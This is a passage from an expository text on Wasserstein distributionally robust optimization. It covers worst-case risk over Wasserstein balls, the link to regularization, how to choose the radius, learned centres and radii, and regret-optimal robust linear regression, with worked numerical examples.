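The distributions P′ form a Wasserstein ball around Q, and the robust decision has the lowest worst-case risk over that ball. If the true distribution P lies in the ball, the robust decision's true risk is at most its worst-case risk.

Suppose the repair firm chooses ε = 3, the actual distance between P and Q. Since calls come only from the two villages, the ball contains every probability from 0.3 to 0.9 for a call from kilometre 0, around the firm's estimate of 0.6. The worst-case risk is 7 for a van at kilometre 0 and 9 for a van at kilometre 10. A van halfway between them always drives 5 kilometres, so the robust firm parks there. Its excess risk is 2, compared with 4 for the plug-in decision, and its forecast of 5 kilometres is correct. The firm prefers the middle whenever ε exceeds 1, the distance from its estimate to the distribution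 in which both villages are equally likely.

### The worst case of a convex loss

Now suppose that ξ can take any value in the whole space and that the loss is convex in ξ. Let L(x) be the Lipschitz constant of the loss of decision x. If Q is the empirical distribution of a record, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that

R_ε(Q,x) = R(Q,x) + ε·L(x).

The risk bound for a fixed decision shows that no distribution in the ball can raise the risk by more than ε·L(x). One can get as close as one likes to this increase by moving a small probability w from one outcome in the record over the distance ε/w in the steepest direction. The transport distance is then w·(ε/w) = ε, the most the ball allows. Along a straight line, the slope of a convex function never falls, and in the steepest direction it approaches L(x). The loss at the distant point is therefore higher by almost L(x)·ε/w, so the risk rises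 by almost ε·L(x), and the gap vanishes as w goes to zero.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the loss max(ξ − 1, 0) and an estimate that puts all probability on 0. Moving probability w to the point ε/w gives a risk of ε − w, which approaches ε as w shrinks but never reaches it.

For the newsvendor with costs of 1 and 3, the loss rises by 3 for each unit of demand above the order, whatever the order is. The worst-case risk is therefore R(Q,x) + 3ε, and because 3ε is the same for every order, the robust order is the ordinary one for every ε. This holds even though demand cannot be negative, because the argument only needs demand to have no upper limit. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who credit Vishal Gupta with the observation, suggest that it could explain why decisions based on simple sample averages perform surprisingly well in such problems. The robust and ordinary decisions are also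 the same for the producer who can buy missing units at 5 or 8, because the highest dual price is 8 at every production level.

Robustness corrects the predicted risk for the shop that mistook its sales for demand. The shop's forecast was at distance 8 from the true distribution, and the shop expected a risk of 18 from ordering 60 units. With ε = 8 it still orders 60, so the excess risk remains 4.5, but it now expects a risk of 18 + 3 × 8 = 42, which is the true risk.

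Known limits on ξ can change the robust order. Suppose the forecast is a demand of exactly 50, demand can never exceed 100, and ε = 20. The worst distribution for an order of 50 puts probability 0.4 on a demand of 100, which gives a risk of 60. The robust choice is an order of 75, which has the lowest worst-case risk, 45.

### Robustness as a penalty

When L(x) depends on the decision, the term ε·L(x) works as a penalty on decisions whose loss is steep. The investor with positions between −1 and 1 has the loss −xξ, so L(x) = |x|. If the estimated mean return is m, the worst-case risk is

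−xm + ε·|x|.

When ε is larger than the absolute value of m, the best position is 0. In the earlier example, the estimated mean was −0.01, the true mean was 0.01, and the distance was 0.02. An investor who uses ε = 0.02 stays out of the market and has an excess risk of 0.01, half that of the plug-in position. If the estimate had been correct, staying out would still have had an excess risk of 0.01, while the plug-in position would have had none.

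Linear prediction works the same way. Suppose an analyst predicts a quantity y, such as electricity demand, from a list of inputs z, such as temperatures, by the weighted sum a·z, and the loss is the absolute error |y − a·z|. The uncertain quantity is the pair (z,y). Its loss changes fastest in the direction (−a,1), so with Euclidean distance L(a) = √(1 + ‖a‖²), and the robust analyst minimizes

average absolute error over the record + ε·√(1 + ‖a‖²).

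Suppose two thermometers gave identical readings throughout the record. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then fit the record as well as weights of 5 and −4. With ε = 0.1 the penalty is 0.12 for the first pair and 0.65 for the second, so the robust analyst prefers equal weights. The second pair has a larger penalty because its predictions are more sensitive to errors in the readings. If the first thermometer reads 0.08 degrees too high and the second 0.06 degrees too low, the prediction changes by 0.64 with weights of 5 and −4, but by only 0.01 with equal weights.

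Statisticians have long added such penalties to keep a model from fitting the noise in its data, a practice called regularization. In the worst-case formula, the penalty's multiplier ε is the distance by which the data may be wrong. The choice of distance determines the shape of the penalty. If the distance between two data points is their largest difference in any one component, L(a) becomes 1 plus the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the penalty used by the lasso, a method that sets many weights to exactly zero. If only the inputs can be wrong and y is exact, the penalty is ε·‖a‖.

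In portfolio choice, the penalty favours spreading money evenly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider a portfolio with no negative weights and judge it by its expected loss and the average of its worst losses. The Lipschitz constant is then proportional to the length of the vector of weights, which is smallest when all the weights are equal. They prove that the robust portfolio approaches equal weights as ε grows.

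### Worst cases that cannot happen

The proof of the worst-case formula also suggests the main criticism of the method, which is that a decision-maker may pay for protection against something that cannot occur. If the forecast is a demand of exactly 50 and ε = 1, the worst case for an order of 50 may be a demand of 1,000,050 with probability one in a million, but no shop has that many customers.

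Kuhn and colleagues see allowing far outcomes as an advantage, because the worst case then includes disasters that are not in the record. They contrast this with balls based on relative entropy, which measures how different two distributions are and is infinite whenever P′ allows an outcome that Q rules out. Such a ball around a record of N observations contains only distributions on those N points, so P lies outside every such ball if it has a density.

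The criticism is weaker than it looks, because the worst case often does not require distant outcomes. For a linear loss, shifting every outcome by ε in the steepest direction raises the risk by exactly ε·L(x). For the absolute prediction error, a shift of ε at each data point does the same, as with the two thermometers. If a newsvendor orders 75 units when the forecast is uniform between 0 and 100, raising the highest quarter of demands by 8 units produces the worst case for ε = 2. Kuhn and colleagues state that no distribution attains the worst case under the conditions of the formula, but these examples contradict that. Probability has to move infinitely far only if the estimate puts no probability where the loss already rises at its full rate, as with the loss max(ξ − 1, 0) and an estimate that puts all probability at 0.

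In that case, the decision-maker can exclude implausible distributions by limiting ξ, or by using W2, which charges for the square of the distance moved. With ε = 0.1 the results are:

| Ball | Worst distribution | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| W1, any ξ | ever smaller probability, ever further away | 0.1 |
| W1, ξ at most 2 | probability 0.05 at ξ = 2 | 0.05 |
| W2, any ξ | probability 0.0025 at ξ = 2 | 0.0025 |

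The last row looks far less pessimistic because the W2 ball of radius 0.1 is a much smaller set. It would need a radius of 0.45 to contain the distribution in the row above, and its worst-case risk would then also be 0.05. The advantage of W2 here is that the worst case is an outcome of 2 instead of one infinitely far away.

### How large the ball must be

If the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β, the true risk of the robust decision is at most its worst-case risk with at least the same probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the bound of Fournier and Guillin to choose such a radius for N independent observations of a list of m numbers. They assume light tails, meaning that the average of exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ) is finite for some a above 1. Apart from the case m = 2, which needs a slightly different formula, and for large enough N, the radius is

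ε = ( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂·N) )^(1/max(m,2)),

where c₁ and c₂ depend only on m and the tails.

Raising the confidence adds little to the radius, since β enters only through its logarithm, but in high dimensions the radius shrinks as slowly as W1 does. In the earlier ten-dimensional example with 10,000 observations, using a ball that contains P requires a safety margin ε·L of at least 18, on losses that vary by no more than 100.

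The guarantee also concerns only the level of the risk, but *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) bounds the excess risk of the robust decision.

 If every loss has Lipschitz constant L, r is the actual distance between P and Q, and ε is at least r, then

excess risk of the robust decision ≤ L·(ε + r).

The proof compares the robust decision with the truly best one, x₀. The worst-case risk of the robust decision is at most that of x₀. Every distribution in the ball lies within ε + r of P, so the worst-case risk of x₀ is at most v(P) + L·(ε + r). Even with the ideal radius ε = r, the bound on the excess risk is 2L·r, the same as for the plug-in decision. Robust decisions can do better in particular problems, but this argument does not prove that.

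Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the theoretical radius too cautious for practice because its constants are larger than necessary, its formula ignores the observed data, and the worst-case risk can exceed the true risk even if P lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by testing decisions on data held back from the optimization. In their simulations with ten assets and samples of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations, the true performance of the robust portfolio improved as the radius grew to a critical value, then worsened. Near that value, the share of simulations in which the worst-case risk was at least the true risk rose sharply towards 1. They found this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it.

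### Radii of order 1/√N

A ball can be useful even if it doesn't contain P. Suppose there are 1,000 allowed decisions with convex losses, and ξ lies in a region of diameter 1, so the loss of decision x varies by at most L(x). By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, every estimated risk is within 0.023·L(x) of the true one. If the distributions in the ball can place probability anywhere in the space, the worst-case risk is the estimated risk plus ε·L(x), so with a radius of 0.023 it is at least the true risk for every decision. The same radius works in any dimension. In the ten-dimensional example, P is at least 0.18 from the estimate, far outside this ball.

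The argument fails if the set of decisions is too rich. The company that offered one product for each of its 10,000 recorded customers had an estimated risk of 0 and a true risk of at least 0.18. Its loss has Lipschitz constant 1, so its worst-case risk within radius ε is at most ε. A radius below 0.18 therefore gives no valid guarantee.

Gao (2020), *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives a finite-sample guarantee for general losses that avoids the slow rate. Much as in the argument above, the robust problem with a suitable radius balances the average loss against the variation of the loss, measured by its Lipschitz constant or its gradient. The proof uses a transportation-information inequality, which bounds the Wasserstein distance between P and another distribution in terms of their relative entropy. For W1, this requires P to have tails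 about as light as those of a normal distribution. The family of losses must also be simple enough to estimate all their averages at once from one sample.

Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy proposed a different criterion in 2019. They ask only that the ball contain some distribution for which the truly best decision is optimal. Suppose the decision x is a guess at ξ and the loss is the squared distance between them, so that the best guess is the mean. The closest distribution to Q with the true mean is Q itself, shifted by the error in the mean. With 10,000 observations in the ten-dimensional ball, this shift averages at most 0.005. Their theory holds in the limit of large samples, for problems such as regression in which the data have finite variances and a smooth first-order condition determines the best coefficients. Meeting their criterion does not guarantee that the worst-case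 risk is an upper limit on the true risk.

### Learning the centre and the radius

The centre of the ball does not have to be the empirical distribution. Guo lets one model predict the distribution and another predict the radius, and proves that the usual guarantee holds as long as the ball contains P with the required probability. The lowest worst-case risk also obeys a risk bound of its own. Write v_ε(Q) for it. If all losses have Lipschitz constant L, then

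|v_ε(Q) − v_δ(Q′)| ≤ L·( W1(Q,Q′) + |ε − δ| )

for any two centres Q and Q′ and any two radii ε and δ. With both radii at zero, this is the original risk bound.

To calibrate the radius, Guo trains a model to predict the distance between the estimate and the truth, then tests it on further simulated problems whose true distributions are known. Suppose there are 99 tests and the target is 95%. Guo records how much the actual distance exceeded the prediction in each test, and adds the 95th smallest of these errors to every new prediction. If the new problem comes from the same source as the 99 tests, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it is at most the added margin with probability at least 0.95.

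Guo tested the method on 25,000 simulated newsvendor problems with costs of 1 per unsold unit and 4 per missing unit:

| Centre and radius | Ball contains P | Average radius | Average excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of demands, radius from resampling | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Fitted model, calibrated radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Fitted model, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

Calibration brought the coverage to its target, but the orders were worse than those based on the record alone. The two rows with a fitted model have the same excess risk because a newsvendor's order depends only on the centre, not on the radius.

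A second test used portfolios of five assets and balls around the record with a resampled radius of about 0.03. P lay outside the ball in all 4,000 problems, according to an approximate calculation of the distance. The worst-case risk was still at least the true risk every time, and the average excess risk was practically the same as with calibrated balls more than four times as wide. About a third of the distance calculations did not converge, so the approximation is rough, but the result fits the argument that the ball need not contain P.

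Calibration also depends on new problems resembling the old ones. When Guo deliberately used a wrong model to predict the distribution from other information, calibrated balls meant to contain P in 95% of cases did so in only 19.4%.

### Squared errors

Most regression uses the squared error, which has no Lipschitz constant on the whole space. As with the producer's rare cold spells, moving a tiny probability far enough can then raise the risk by any amount. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, for the loss ξ², the worst-case risk over a W1 ball is infinite for every positive radius ε.

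With W2 it is finite. The prediction error y − a·z changes by at most √(1 + ‖a‖²) times the distance that a data point moves, so the root of the mean squared error can rise by at most ε·√(1 + ‖a‖²). Some distribution in the ball attains this, and the worst-case risk is

( √R(Q,a) + ε·√(1 + ‖a‖²) )².

This follows from a dual formula in Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, who ask how far robust regression reduces the excess risk. For one input and one predicted quantity, let a be the best slope, σ² the mean squared error that remains, and s² the mean square of the input. Their condition number is then

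κ = 1 + a² + σ²/s².

They prove that when the estimate and the truth are a small W2 distance ε apart, the lowest excess risk any method can guarantee is about κ·ε².

The first term comes from errors in y. If these are proportional to the input and have root mean square ε, they tilt the line by ε/s, which raises the risk by (ε/s)²·s² = ε². The other two terms come from errors in the input, which raise the risk more when the slope is steep or when the input varies little compared with the noise.

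With a = 2, σ = 1 and s = 1, κ is 6. At ε = 0.1 the excess risk is therefore about 0.06, although the risk of the original line can rise from 1 to 1.50. The excess risk is second order in the distance, as it was for the investor with a holding cost.

Nietert and Kuhn also give a bound that holds at any distance. The coefficients that are best for Q have an excess risk under P of at most

4·κ·W2(P,Q)²,

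where κ is the condition number of Q, which the analyst can compute. If the input hardly varies in the estimate, κ is huge and ordinary least squares can fail badly. Suppose the true input has a root mean square of 0.1 and ε is slightly more than 0.1. The estimate may then show an input that barely varies, and tiny errors in y can produce any slope at all.

### Guarding against regret

A low worst-case risk does not imply a low worst-case excess risk. The repair firm with ε = 3 could instead choose the parking spot whose excess risk is lowest in the worst case, which is at kilometre 3.3:

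| Van parked at | Criterion that selects it | Highest risk in the ball | Highest excess risk in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| kilometre 0 | risk under the estimate | 7 | 4 |
| kilometre 3.3 | worst-case excess risk | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| kilometre 5 | worst-case risk | 5 | 4 |

The middle of the road is a poor choice if 90% of calls come from kilometre 0. Its risk of 5 is no higher than before, but a van at kilometre 0 would drive only 1 kilometre on average.

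In regression, this difference grows with the number of quantities to predict. With only one, minimizing the worst-case risk achieves an excess risk of order κ·ε², the best possible. With many, and at least as many inputs, the excess risk of this method can be larger by a factor of about the square root of the number of quantities. Noise in the predicted quantities adds an amount to the risk that no choice of coefficients can remove. This amount cancels out of the excess risk but affects the worst-case risk, so minimizing the worst-case risk can lead to coefficients that are much too large.

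Nietert and Kuhn prove that two other methods achieve the best rate for any number of predicted quantities. The first minimizes the worst-case excess risk directly, and they show how to write it as a convex problem. The second is simpler to compute and adds ε²·‖A‖² to the average squared error, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the coefficient matrix A can stretch a list of inputs.

Neither method needs a sample large enough to make W2 small, because the squared error depends on the distribution only through the averages of products of two components. The relevant distance between the sample and the true distribution therefore shrinks like 1/√N.

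Their simulations used corrupted data to predict between 10 and 200 quantities from the same number of inputs. The excess risk from minimizing the worst-case risk grew like the square root of the dimension, while the excess risk of the two other methods stayed level. The simple penalty did best when the analyst supplied a radius smaller than the actual corruption, and minimizing the worst-case excess risk did best for most larger radii. When the radius was far too large, ordinary least squares beat all the robust methods.
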